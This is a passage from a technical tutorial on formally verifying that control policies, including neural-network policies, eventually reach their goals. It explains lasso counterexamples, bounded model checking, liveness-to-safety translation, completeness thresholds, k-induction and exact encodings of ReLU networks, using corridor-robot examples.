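
This argument assumes that the observer has only the run. The proof could use any sequence of states to continue the run and satisfy F p, but a model of the closed loop can rule out most of those sequences. In the corridor, the robot under policy B is in cell 2 at steps 2 and 4. Since the cell number is the whole state of this deterministic closed loop, the same cell always has the same successor, so the robot must repeat cells 2 and 3 for ever. Five states of the run, together with the model, refute F goal. Verification researchers call a finite run that returns to an earlier state a lasso, and the next section describes how solvers search for one.

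The model is essential here because a log rarely contains the whole state. For example, a policy C might behave like B but have one bit of memory that records whether it has been in cell 3 before. It steps back from cell 3 on the first visit and goes on to cell 4 on the second.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell under policy B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
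| Cell under policy C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Up to step 5, the log of cells is the same for both and shows the same apparent loop, yet C arrives one step later. Bauer and colleagues do not apply the loop argument to monitoring because an observed state usually holds only the values of some variables, so seeing it twice does not show that the loop can continue. In a non-deterministic environment, even a repeated full state shows only that the run can loop forever. This refutes the claim that all runs arrive, but the observed robot may still reach its goal.

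A model can also rule out arrival when no state repeats. In a language-model agent, the conversation grows at every turn, so the full state may never recur. Many such agents follow a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as a model call or a human review and whose edges are the permitted transitions. Xavier and colleagues compute which nodes a run can reach from the start, then search backwards from the exits to find which of those nodes have a path to an exit. A run that enters one of the others can never finish, whatever the language model writes. Among 18 workflows they built as test cases, this check caught a brainstorming team whose members took turns with no path to an exit. Structural checks like this one took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

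When we know less about the system, we can draw only a weaker conclusion. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that observes the states of a system with fixed transition probabilities but is given only a lower bound on those probabilities. The monitor can give a verdict on a liveness property with a level of confidence. For example, if every possible transition has at least a 1 per cent chance and the system stays in the same few states for a long time, there is unlikely to be a way out that it has not yet taken.

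A policy cannot reach the exit if the graph of permitted moves has no path there, but it may also fail to arrive when a path exists. In the corridor, the permitted moves lead from every cell to cell 4, but policy B never makes the last move.

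## How does a bounded search find a run that never arrives?

A reader can spot policy B's lasso in the corridor, but for a closed loop with billions of states a program has to search for one. The usual method is bounded model checking, which *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced for computer circuits. The method fixes a number of steps k and builds a logical formula that has a solution exactly when there is a counterexample of that length. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true, then either finds a counterexample or reports that none of that length exists. If none exists, the user raises k and tries again.

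### Unrolling the closed loop

The formula has two ingredients. I(s) is true if s is a permitted initial state, and T(s, s′) is true if the closed loop can go from s to s′ in one step. T therefore covers the observation, the action that the policy chooses and the environment's possible responses. For policy B, with c for the current cell and c′ for the next one, T is

(c ≤ 2 ∧ c′ = c + 1) ∨ (c = 3 ∧ c′ = 2) ∨ (c = 4 ∧ c′ = 4)

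Unrolling means writing one copy of T for each step, with separate variables for each state:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)

Every solution of this formula is a finite run of k steps. The solver assigns all the states together, including the initial state and, in a non-deterministic environment, the environment's responses. In the corridor, a run of k = 3 steps has four states, and each cell number fits in three bits, so the formula needs 12 true-or-false variables. If the policy is a neural network, each copy of T contains the whole network. A later section covers how many copies solvers can handle.

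### Two queries that are easy to confuse

The unrolled formula describes all runs of k steps, so we still have to restrict it to runs that fail to reach the goal. We can do this in two ways.

- Query 1: is there a run that avoids the goal from step 0 to step k? The formula is the unrolling together with ¬goal(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬goal(sₖ).
- Query 2: is there such a run whose last state also has a transition back to one of the states s₀ to sₖ? The formula is that of query 1 together with T(sₖ, s₀) ∨ T(sₖ, s₁) ∨ … ∨ T(sₖ, sₖ).

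A solution to query 1 refutes F[0,k] goal, which is arrival within k steps. It doesn't refute F goal, because the robot may arrive at step k+1. A solution to query 2 does refute F goal, because the closed loop can follow the transition back to an earlier state and repeat the same states forever, and none of them is the goal.

For the two corridor policies, starting in cell 0, the solver would answer as follows:

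| k | Cells under policy A | Query 1 | Query 2 | Cells under policy B | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 1 | yes | no | 0 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0 1 2 | yes | no | 0 1 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 1 2 3 | yes | no | 0 1 2 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0 1 2 3 4 | no | no | 0 1 2 3 2 | yes | yes |

At k = 2, policy B has no solution to query 2, because the only successor of cell 2 is cell 3, which the run has not visited yet. At k = 3, the last state is cell 3 and its successor is cell 2, so the solver finds the loop 2, 3. Policy A produces the same four cells, but its next cell is 4, so there is no loop. Query 1 alone would return the run 0 1 2 3 for both policies at k = 3. Someone who took that run as proof of non-arrival would reject policy A, which arrives one step later.

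If the robot may start in any cell, policy B fails query 2 at k = 1, since a run can start in cell 2, move to cell 3 and return. Raising k from 0 in steps of one gives a shortest counterexample, which is usually the easiest to understand.

The original example in the 1999 paper is a three-bit register that shifts its contents one place at each step. It should be empty after three shifts, but a design error makes the circuit feed in a 1 instead of a 0. The requirement is F (register = 000). At k = 2, Biere and colleagues find a solution in which all three states are 111. From 111 the register moves to 111 again, so it never empties.

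A bounded search also needs a rule for evaluating formulas on a finite run that does not loop. The convention here is to treat "always" as false on such a run, because the formula inside it might fail at the next step. On the run through cells 0, 1, 2 under policy B, F goal and G ¬goal are therefore both false, although in ordinary LTL each is the negation of the other. This prevents false alarms, because a counterexample to F goal must satisfy G ¬goal, which a run without a loop can never do.

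### Details of the loop condition

Papers can report depths that differ by one for the same lasso because they define the loop differently. The 1999 version requires a transition from the last state back to an earlier one. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) instead requires the last state to equal an earlier one. Under that definition, Policy B's lasso appears at k = 4 rather than 3, as 0 1 2 3 2, because the run must include cell 2 twice.

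Both versions require the repetition to occur within one run. This is easy to get wrong when a tool computes sets of states instead of individual runs. Hosseini and colleagues correctly describe their lasso search for neural policies as a search for one path that revisits a state. But their pseudocode computes the set of goal-avoiding states the system can be in at each step, and reports a lasso as soon as the sets for two steps overlap. Suppose policy A may start in cell 0 or cell 1. The possible cells are {0, 1} at step 0 and {1, 2} at step 1. Both sets contain cell 1, so the pseudocode would report a violation, although policy A arrives from either start. One run starts in cell 1 and another passes through it a step later, but no run visits it twice. Query 2 avoids this error because s₀ to sₖ all belong to the same solution.

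### How fast the search was

Before 1999, tools for large circuits mostly used binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which store a set of states as a compressed graph. These tools can prove a property outright, but on some circuits the graph outgrows the computer's memory. A solver that looks for a single run doesn't need to store the set of all reachable states.

Biere and colleagues tested a circuit that shares one resource among several users and must eventually acknowledge every request. This requirement holds only if no gate in the circuit delays forever, so the model includes that assumption for each gate. When they removed several of these assumptions, the requirement became false. For 15 users, an improved BDD-based tool took 1,429 seconds to find a counterexample, while both solvers they tried found a lasso at k = 2 in about a second or less. On the correct circuit, the faster solver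 took one second to rule out counterexamples at k = 5 but 168 seconds at k = 10. The researchers had deliberately picked circuits on which BDDs were known to perform badly, so the comparison shows that the new method can be much faster, but not how often it is.

### Why looking for lassos is enough

Query 2 finds only violations that repeat. A run could also avoid the goal without settling into a repeating pattern, for example if gusts of wind push a robot between cells 1 and 2 in an irregular order. *HyperLasso*, a recent paper on bounded model checking, notes that not every infinite path is a lasso, but that any property that is false in a finite model has a lasso-shaped counterexample, and the proof of this for F p is short.

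Suppose the closed loop has N states and some run s₀, s₁, s₂, … never satisfies p. The first N+1 states of this run must include a repeat, so sᵢ = sⱼ for some i < j ≤ N. Since the run goes from sⱼ₋₁ to sⱼ, the closed loop permits a transition from sⱼ₋₁ back to sᵢ. Another run can therefore follow the original up to sⱼ₋₁ and then repeat the states from sᵢ to sⱼ₋₁ forever. This run contains only states from the original, so p is false at every step.

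The lasso may differ from the original run. The wind may never push the robot in a regular pattern, but the model allows it, and one allowed run refutes a claim about all runs. The proof also depends on N being finite. On a continuous track, a robot can creep towards its goal forever without repeating a state, a case covered in a later section.

For other formulas, closing the loop at the first repeated state can destroy the violation. Take the response formula G(r → F p), which requires a visit after every call. Suppose a broken robot never leaves cell 0 and the environment may place a call at any step. On the following run, a call comes at step 2 and the robot never answers it:

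| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the closed loop | cell 0 | cell 0 | cell 0, call | cell 0 | cell 0 | cell 0 for ever |
| Call left unanswered? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes for ever |

The states at steps 0 and 1 are the same, but a loop closed there gives a run without any calls, which satisfies the formula vacuously. The loop has to come after the call. The state of the closed-loop system is the same before and after the call, and only the last row of the table, which records how far the violation has progressed, differs.

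An automaton keeps this record. Every LTL formula has a corresponding Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step. Some of its states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading that run. To find a violation, one builds the automaton for the negated requirement, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the requirement. In the example, this automaton has the states "no" and "yes" from the table. At a call it may move to "yes", which is accepting, and it can stay there only as long as the robot is away from the target.

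The closed loop and the automaton together form a product, whose states are pairs such as (cell 0, yes). The proof for F p carries over, except that the repeated pair must be accepting. If some run violates the requirement, the automaton accepts it, so the corresponding run of the product passes through accepting pairs infinitely often. There are only finitely many pairs, so some accepting pair occurs twice. Repeating the part between its two occurrences gives a lasso that passes through this pair in every round, so the automaton accepts the lasso too. Deleting the automaton's half of each pair leaves a lasso of the closed loop that violates the requirement. In the table, (cell 0, yes) occurs at steps 3 and 4, which gives the correct loop.

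Biere and colleagues use the product in their proof but not in their 1999 encoding. For each possible start of the loop, they write constraints that evaluate the negated formula directly on the resulting lasso. The solver can choose any lasso, not just the one formed by the first repetition. This makes the search simpler to set up. According to the 2006 paper, however, the size of the constraints can grow with the cube of k for formulas that contain "until", while its new encodings grow only in proportion to k.

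The 2006 paper also describes the mistake of encoding "eventually" with only its one-step equation, which allows F (cell 4) to be true at every state in policy B's loop. If cell 4 were a stairwell that the robot must never enter, a solver could then falsely report that the robot enters it. Biere and colleagues give the simplest case, a single state that leads to itself. They fix the mistake by also requiring p to hold at some state inside the loop if "eventually p" is true at the end of the lasso.

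### Turning an "eventually" check into a safety check

Many verification tools check only safety properties. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, showed how to use such a tool for F p without changing the tool itself. They add a few variables to the model, and these make a completed loop visible in a single state. The additions are:

- a copy with room for one complete state of the original model, empty at first
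- a free choice at every step between saving the current state and waiting, where the model can save only once
- a flag "saved", which becomes true at the step after the save
- a flag "live", which becomes true at the step after p has held and then stays true.

The safety property to check is then: whenever the current state equals the saved copy, "live" is true. A violation under policy B looks like this:

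| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Choice | wait | wait | save | – | – |
| Saved copy | empty | empty | empty | 2 | 2 |
| Live | false | false | false | false | false |

At step 4 the robot is back in the saved cell and has not been at the goal. The model can save at any step, and the tool covers every choice, including saving cell 2 at step 2, even though nothing at that step shows that cell 2 will recur. Under policy A the only state that recurs is cell 4. By the time it does, "live" is true, so the safety property holds for every choice of when to save.

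The translation is correct for the same reason that lassos are enough. If a run avoids p forever, it repeats some state, and saving that state at its first occurrence leads to a violation. Conversely, a violation occurs when a saved state recurs after a stretch without p. Because the saved copy holds the complete state, the closed loop can repeat that stretch forever.

Schuppan and Biere (2004), in *Efficient reduction of finite state model checking to reachability analysis*, give similar translations for other common formulas. The save mechanism stays the same, and only the flag changes:

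| Requirement | When the saved state returns, there is a violation unless |
|---|---|
| F p | p has held at some step so far |
| GF p | p has held at some step since the save |
| FG p | p has held at every step since the save |
| G(r → F p) | no call is waiting for an answer, or p has held since the save |

"Since the save" includes the saved state itself. The middle rows give different results for the shuttling robot, which alternates between cells 3 and 4. Whichever cell the model saves, the robot has been at the target by the time it returns to that cell, so GF p holds. It has also been away from the target, so FG p fails. For a formula that is not in the table, one can build the product with the automaton and add a flag that records whether the loop has passed through an accepting state.

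The main drawback is that the saved copy roughly doubles the number of state variables. If a state of the original model takes n bits, a state of the new model takes 2n + 2: n more for the copy, one to record whether the copy is in use, and one for "live". The number of possible states grows from N to 2N(N + 1), so the corridor goes from 5 states to 60. A model with a million states would grow to about two trillion, although only a small part of them may be reachable.

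In practice the slowdown can be much smaller than these figures. Biere and colleagues tested the translation on the FireWire protocol, in which connected devices must eventually elect a leader. With four devices, a BDD-based tool took 357 seconds to prove the original requirement and 1,376 seconds to prove the translated one. When the model contained a bug, the times were 205 and 644 seconds. The later paper also reports an example on which the translated check is exponentially faster.

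The saved copy doesn't need every variable. Schuppan and Biere leave out external inputs, variables that cannot affect the requirement and variables that stay constant after the start, although the tool may then miss the shortest counterexample. The copy usually has to include a policy's memory. If it held only policy C's cell number and not its memory bit, the tool would report a loop at step 4, two steps before the robot arrives. Including the memory bit prevents this false alarm because the two states then differ. For a recurrent neural network, the copy has to include the entire hidden state.

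## What does a search to depth k guarantee?

At a given depth k, we can search for a run that avoids the goal (query 1) and for a lasso that avoids it (query 2). Each search can succeed or fail, and only two of these four outcomes determine whether the policy eventually reaches the goal.

### Four outcomes

| Result at depth k | What follows |
|---|---|
| Query 1 has no solution | Every run reaches the goal by step k, so F[0,k] goal and F goal are both true |
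| Query 1 has a solution | Some run has not reached the goal by step k, but it may arrive later |
| Query 2 has a solution | Some run never reaches the goal, so F goal is false |
| Query 2 has no solution | No goal-avoiding lasso fits into k steps, and nothing follows about F goal |

Any solution to query 2 also solves query 1, so running both queries gives one of three results: a proof, a refutation, or a run that is late but does not loop. In the corridor, the solver refutes F goal for policy B at k = 3 and proves it for policy A at k = 4.

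Increasing k never reverses a verdict. If no run avoids the goal for k steps, none avoids it for k+1 steps. A lasso that fits into k steps also fits into k+1, because the run can take one more step around the loop.

The phrase "no counterexample up to depth 20" is ambiguous for this reason. If it refers to query 1, it is a complete proof of F goal. If it refers to query 2, it guarantees nothing about any run, since every run might be on a 30-state loop that has not closed by step 20. Readers used to safety properties can easily miss this, because a depth-k search that finds no violation of G p at least shows that p holds for the first k steps.

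The table also assumes that the solver works with the exact closed loop. Many tools for neural networks instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this larger set contains no run that avoids the goal, the proof of arrival is valid. But a late run or a lasso may exist only in the approximation, so such a tool can prove arrival but cannot refute it. Hosseini and colleagues restrict their lasso search to an exact solver for this reason. The approximation also tends to get worse with depth. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes this for one representative method, and only three of the methods in its comparison table analyze more than one step.

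### What unrolling, lassos and invariants can each settle

Hosseini and colleagues compare unrolling and lasso search with a third method, inductive invariants. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step leaves. Their comparison also covers "release", where q R p is true if p holds up to and including the first step at which q holds, or forever if q never holds.

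| Method | F p | G p | p U q | q R p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling to depth k | can prove | can refute | can prove or refute | can prove or refute |
| Lasso search | can refute | neither | can refute | can refute |
| Inductive invariant | can refute | can prove | can refute | can prove |

"Can" means that the method succeeds on some formulas of that form. On others it ends without an answer.

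For F p, the entries for unrolling and lasso search are the two decisive outcomes above. An invariant refutes F p if p holds in none of its states, since every run then stays in states where p is false. Under policy B, starting from cell 0, the set {0, 1, 2, 3} is an invariant because each of these cells leads to another one in the set, so we can refute F goal without following the run. This method applies in fewer cases than lasso search because it works only if every run from the chosen initial states fails. If gusts of wind sometimes carried the robot from cell 3 to cell 4, the set would no longer be an invariant, but the loop between cells 2 and 3 would still be a counterexample.

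An invariant cannot prove F p, because it shows only that runs stay within a set of states, not that they ever reach one where p holds. The whole corridor is an invariant for both policies.

Unrolling to depth k can refute G p, because one reachable state without p is enough, but it cannot prove G p, because p may fail at step k+1. An invariant proves G p if p holds in every state it contains. If the invariant also contains states without p, it does not refute G p, because those states may be unreachable.

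In the non-deterministic environments Hosseini and colleagues have in mind, lasso search does not help prove or refute G p. A lasso is a single run, so even if p always holds on it, p may fail on another run. If p fails somewhere on the lasso, the finite run up to that state already refutes G p, without completing the lasso. But if the closed loop is deterministic and has a single initial state, as in the corridor, the lasso is the only run, and evaluating any LTL formula on it gives a final answer.

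### When is k large enough?

A fruitless lasso search becomes informative once k is so large that a longer search could not find anything new. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (2004), define a completeness threshold as a number CT for which this implication is true:

no counterexample of length CT or less ⇒ the model satisfies the formula

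A search to depth N, where N is the number of non-goal states, is enough to decide F goal. A run that avoids the goal from step 0 to step N visits N+1 non-goal states, so it must repeat one, which gives a lasso, as in the previous section. At depth N, therefore, either query 1 has no solution and every run reaches the goal, or both queries have solutions and F goal is false.

Query 1 cannot in general stop earlier. In the corridor, policy A passes through all four non-goal cells, so the proof requires k = 4.

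In a 2002 paper, Biere and colleagues turned this argument into a translation that adds a counter to the model and checks, when the counter reaches the number of states, whether the goal has occurred. They presented it only as an illustration, because a tool would have to go through that many steps on every model, even if the runs reach the goal or start to loop much sooner.

For a learned policy, N is usually enormous. Take a pole balanced on a cart, whose state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. If the computer stores each as a 32-bit number, the state has 128 bits, so the number of possible states is

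2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

Some of these states are goal states and many may be unreachable, so their number is an upper bound on N. A solver that could add a billion steps per second would still need about 10²² years to reach that bound. Memory raises the bound further, to more than 10³⁴⁶ for a recurrent network with 32 hidden values of 32 bits each.

Runs usually repeat a state long before they have visited every state. The recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice, accounts for this. For F goal, we need only consider paths that start in an initial state and avoid the goal. If the longest such path with no repeated state has r steps, any run that avoids the goal for r+1 steps must repeat a state, so query 1 gives a final answer at depth r+1. Kroening and Strichman (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters*, established the recurrence diameter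 as a threshold for this kind of property. If a robot starts in cell 2 under policy B, it moves to cell 3 and then returns to cell 2, so r is 1 although N is 4.

Safety properties have a smaller threshold. For G p, it is the diameter, the greatest distance between any two reachable states, measured along the shortest path. The diameter can be much smaller than the recurrence diameter. For example, if wind can carry a robot from any of five cells to any other in one step, the diameter is 1, but the recurrence diameter is 4 because the robot can visit all five cells before it repeats one.

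A lasso search can sometimes use these shorter distances too. Clarke and colleagues extended the idea to all LTL formulas by working on the product of the model and the automaton for the negated formula. A shortest lasso there is no longer than the shortest path to some accepting state plus the shortest path from that state back to itself. They proved that the threshold is either the recurrence diameter plus one or the sum of the greatest distance from an initial state and the diameter, whichever is smaller. In the wind example, if all five cells are non-goal cells, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and a robot that goes from one cell to another and back does trace a lasso of two steps. The recurrence diameter plus one is 5.

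### Why a smaller threshold is hard to find

The smallest threshold is 0 if F goal is true, because there is no counterexample of any length. Otherwise, it is the length of the shortest counterexample. Clarke and colleagues concluded that finding this number is at least as hard as model checking, so they used upper bounds that depend only on the shape of the state graph instead.

Even these bounds are hard to compute. Computing a diameter requires finding shortest paths, which takes time polynomial in the number of states. Finding the longest path that repeats no state is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. In both cases, the number of states can itself be exponential in the number of bits that describe a state.

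In practice, one can use a SAT solver by unrolling k steps, requiring all the states to be different, and raising k until there is no solution. The obvious encoding compares every pair of states, which takes 5,050 comparisons for a path of 100 steps. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) describes a shorter encoding, which includes a circuit that sorts the states so that equal ones are adjacent and only neighbours need comparing. On an artificial benchmark, the new encoding was slower for short paths and faster beyond about 60 steps. At 100 steps it took 2.8 seconds, compared with 3.7 for the old one. Clarke and colleagues found no industrial circuit on which the new encoding helped, because circuits with long enough paths were too hard for the solver.

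The same article explains why searching to the threshold is a poor way to prove a property. The threshold can be exponential in the number of state bits, so the unrolled formula can be exponentially large, and solving it can take time exponential in that size. Other LTL model-checking algorithms avoid the second exponential by recording which states they have visited, which a SAT solver does not do. If a robot passes n obstacles in a row and can go round each on the left or the right, there are 2ⁿ routes to the end, and in the worst case the solver tries them all. Clarke and colleagues modified a solver so that it would not revisit states, but in their experiments it was slower than the ordinary one.

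Some thresholds are small. In one cited study of hardware, about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. Counters were the main cause of long paths in the circuits, and they can have the same effect in a model of a policy's environment. For example, a 32-bit clock that starts at zero produces more than four billion different consecutive states, even if the robot stands still. If neither the policy nor the requirement uses the clock, the modeller should leave it out.

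With real-valued states, there may be no usable depth threshold. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide every bounded formula for their neural systems, but that no algorithm can decide every unbounded one. So no program can compute a sufficient depth for every such system and formula, because searching to that depth would decide the unbounded formula.

### Starting from any state

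k-induction can produce a proof at a much smaller depth. Its usual form proves G p by showing that p holds for the first k steps, and that k consecutive states with p, starting anywhere, always lead to another state with p. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to progress requirements in a tool called whiRL 2.0. They drop the constraint that the run starts in an initial state and search for k consecutive non-goal states:

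T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬goal(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬goal(sₖ)

If this query has no solution, every k consecutive states of every run include a goal state. The policy therefore reaches the goal by step k−1 and visits it at least once every k steps after that. This proves GF goal, which is stronger than F goal. For policy A, the longest sequence of non-goal cells is 0 1 2 3, so the query has no solution at k = 5.

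A solution to the query is inconclusive, because the sequence may start in a state that no run reaches. Suppose a robot starts in cell 1, and policy D moves it right from cells 1, 2 and 3 and keeps it in cell 4, the goal. In cell 0, policy D would push the robot against the wall, and it would stay there for ever. The robot reaches the goal at step 3 and never enters cell 0. Yet the sequence 0 0 0 … solves the query for every k, so raising k will never produce a proof. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is an inductive invariant, because it contains the initial cell and no step leaves it. We can therefore restrict the query to these cells. The longest non-goal sequence is then 1 2 3, and the proof succeeds at k = 4.

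For G p, the TU Graz course slides *SAT-Based Model Checking* describe a more general remedy, which is to consider only sequences in which no state repeats. This makes k-induction complete for finite models, since a shortest path to a bad state never visits a state twice. Using the same constraint in the query for F goal would be a serious mistake, because every counterexample to F goal repeats a state. Under policy B, no sequence of five different non-goal cells exists, so the tool would wrongly conclude at k = 5 that policy B reaches the goal.

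Even a reachable solution does not always refute F goal. A robot that passes through its target and then stays in cell 3 for ever satisfies F goal, but its later states 3 3 3 … solve the query at every k. If a single visit is enough, the modeller can change the model so that a run stays in the goal once it gets there, which makes GF goal and F goal equivalent.

Since k-induction can only prove a property and lasso search can only refute one, Amir and colleagues alternate between the two, raising k until one succeeds or time runs out. In their case study of Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, they count every state as initial because such a controller should recover from any situation. This removes the problem of unreachable starting states, although a solution may still show only that a run reaches the goal late. whiRL 2.0 proved two progress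 properties of Aurora this way, which the next section describes. But *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that k-induction was impractical for a spacecraft docking task, because counterexamples kept appearing where the craft needs complex manoeuvres.

### Counting events instead of steps

A policy can be certain to reach its goal even when there is no bound on the number of steps it takes. Suppose a robot waits at a door that keeps opening, with no limit on the time between openings, and goes through to its goal the first time the door opens. The robot always arrives, but no depth k is large enough to include the arrival in every run. The number of openings is bounded, however, because the robot never needs more than one.

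*A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* (Claessen and Sörensson, 2012) uses such counts in a method called k-liveness. The method first converts the requirement into the form FG q, where q comes from the automaton for the negated requirement. In the example, q is false only when the door opens and the robot has not yet arrived. The algorithm then checks that q is false at most k times, starting with k = 0 and raising k by one after each failure. Each check is a safety check, so any safety tool can do it, including those that prove properties without unrolling to a fixed depth.

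In a finite model, this procedure always ends if the requirement is true. If it never ended, some run would make q false more times than there are states. A state where q is false would then repeat, and the run could follow that loop forever, with q failing on each pass, so the requirement would be false. For plain F goal without a door or a similar assumption, q is false at every step before arrival, so counting failures is the same as counting steps. A later section discusses whether a true F goal always implies a common deadline for all runs.

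Claessen and Sörensson found that the necessary k was often very small in practice. On 52 liveness problems from a hardware verification competition, the basic method performed about as well as two rivals, including the translation to safety that saves a copy of a state. When a requirement is false, the basic method keeps raising k, so they recommend running a bounded search for counterexamples alongside it.

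The other rival, FAIR, looks for an over-approximation of the reachable states in which no state lies on a loop that would violate the requirement. Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner combined it with counting in *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR*, because each method did better on different problems. A newer algorithm, rlive, which Xia, Cimatti and colleagues describe in *Avoiding the Shoals*, also runs a series of safety checks. It refutes candidate counterexamples one at a time and uses each refutation to add a constraint to the model. All of these algorithms are for finite-state systems such as circuits. If the system contains a neural policy, every safety check has to analyze the whole network, so even a search with a small k can require too much computation when the network is large.

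## How far can a neural policy be unrolled, and what has been found?

Unrolling writes one copy of the policy for every step, so the computation a search needs depends on both the network's size and the depth k. In the studies below, which use policies with roughly 10 to 60 hidden neurons, exact searches reached depths of 2 to 20 steps. Few robots can reach a target in that many steps. A short search can still settle whether a policy makes progress, because some policies get stuck in a two-step loop and others provably make the required move at least once every few steps.

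### Encoding a network exactly

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and usually applies a simple function to it. In most policies that researchers have verified, this function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Solvers handle the weighted sums easily because they are linear. ReLU has two cases, and a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can encode which case applies with a binary variable δ (0 or 1).

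Suppose x lies between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive. Then y = ReLU(x) exactly when some choice of δ satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ Uδ,  y ≤ x − L(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. Hosseini and colleagues encode their policies with this "big-M" method.

A policy with 32 ReLUs therefore needs 32 binary variables for one step and 384 for 12 steps. Those 384 variables have 2³⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, possible combinations. A solver can usually discard huge numbers of combinations at once, but no known method always avoids exponential time. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) states that going from one copy of a network with n neurons to t copies raises the worst-case time from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ.

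Tight bounds on x reduce the number of binary variables. A neuron needs none if the lower bound L is at least 0, because it always returns x, or if the upper bound U is at most 0, because it always returns 0.

The environment has to fit the same format. The equations for swinging poles and landing spacecraft contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise-linear functions. A proof then covers only the approximate environment, and someone has to show separately that the approximation error cannot change the result.

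Eliyahu and colleagues chose policies for computer systems because their networks tend to be small. They can be small because experts have already reduced the input to a few meaningful numbers, such as recent delays and loss rates. The networks the paper lists range from 20 neurons, for a job scheduler, to about 1,500, for a database optimizer, and most have fewer than 400. A policy that works from camera images has to extract such features itself, so it needs a much larger network.

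### Why fast bounds become loose

Bound propagation avoids the binary variables. It starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron, from layer to layer and from step to step. These ranges are over-approximations, so they can include values that never occur.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny recurrent network. At every step it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and updates its output z, which starts at 0:

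y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z)

Bound propagation gives the ranges [0, 1] for y₁ and [0, 2] for y₂. The difference y₁ − y₂ is therefore at most 1, so z could grow by 1 at each step. The range for z is [0, 1] after one step, [0, 2] after two and [0, 3] after three.

In fact, z always stays at 0. Since x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ − x₁ is at most x₁ + x₂, so y₁ is at most y₂. Bound propagation misses this because it combines the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂, although no input produces both. It therefore cannot prove that z is at most 2 after three steps, but an exact solver can.

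The two methods work well together. Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation alone, and if that fails, they use the ranges it computed to simplify the exact problem. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second ReLU needs no binary variable at any step.

### Proving arrival with sets of states

Many verification tools start with the set of initial states and, at each step, compute a set of reachable states that contains every possible successor. If the entire set lies inside the goal at some step t, every run is at the goal at that step, which proves F[0,t] goal and therefore F goal. If only part of the set lies inside the goal, some runs may still be outside it.

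This test can fail even if the tool computes the sets exactly, because it requires all runs to be at the goal at the same step. Suppose several robots start at different distances and each one drives through the target without stopping. Every run satisfies F goal, but there may be no step at which all the robots are at the target. The tool can avoid this problem by removing the states that have reached the goal and continuing with the rest until none are left, which shows that every run has reached the goal.

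Over-approximation is a more serious problem, because the errors of one step feed into the next. Consider a robot on a straight track that starts between 7 and 8 metres from its target and halves its distance at every step. The goal is to be within 1 metre of the target. A simple tool computes a range for the distance and a range for the movement, then subtracts one from the other as if they were unrelated:

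| Step | True range of distances (m) | Computed range (m) | Width of computed range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 to 4 | 3 to 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 to 2 | 0.75 to 3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.88 to 1 | −0.75 to 2.63 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.44 to 0.5 | −2.06 to 3 | 5.06 |

A negative distance means that the robot has gone past the target. Every run is within 1 metre of the target by step 3, but the tool cannot prove arrival at any horizon. The goal region is 2 metres wide, and the computed range is already wider than that at step 2 and grows by half at every step, so it will never fit inside the goal.

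Better tools keep track of how the movement depends on the distance, which would solve this example. Another remedy is to split the initial range. With eight equal parts, each part's computed range lies within 1 metre of the target at step 4, and the proof succeeds. But the number of parts grows quickly with the number of values in the state. Splitting each of four values into eight gives 4,096 parts. Even with one value, using ten times as many parts delays the growth of the computed range by fewer than six steps.

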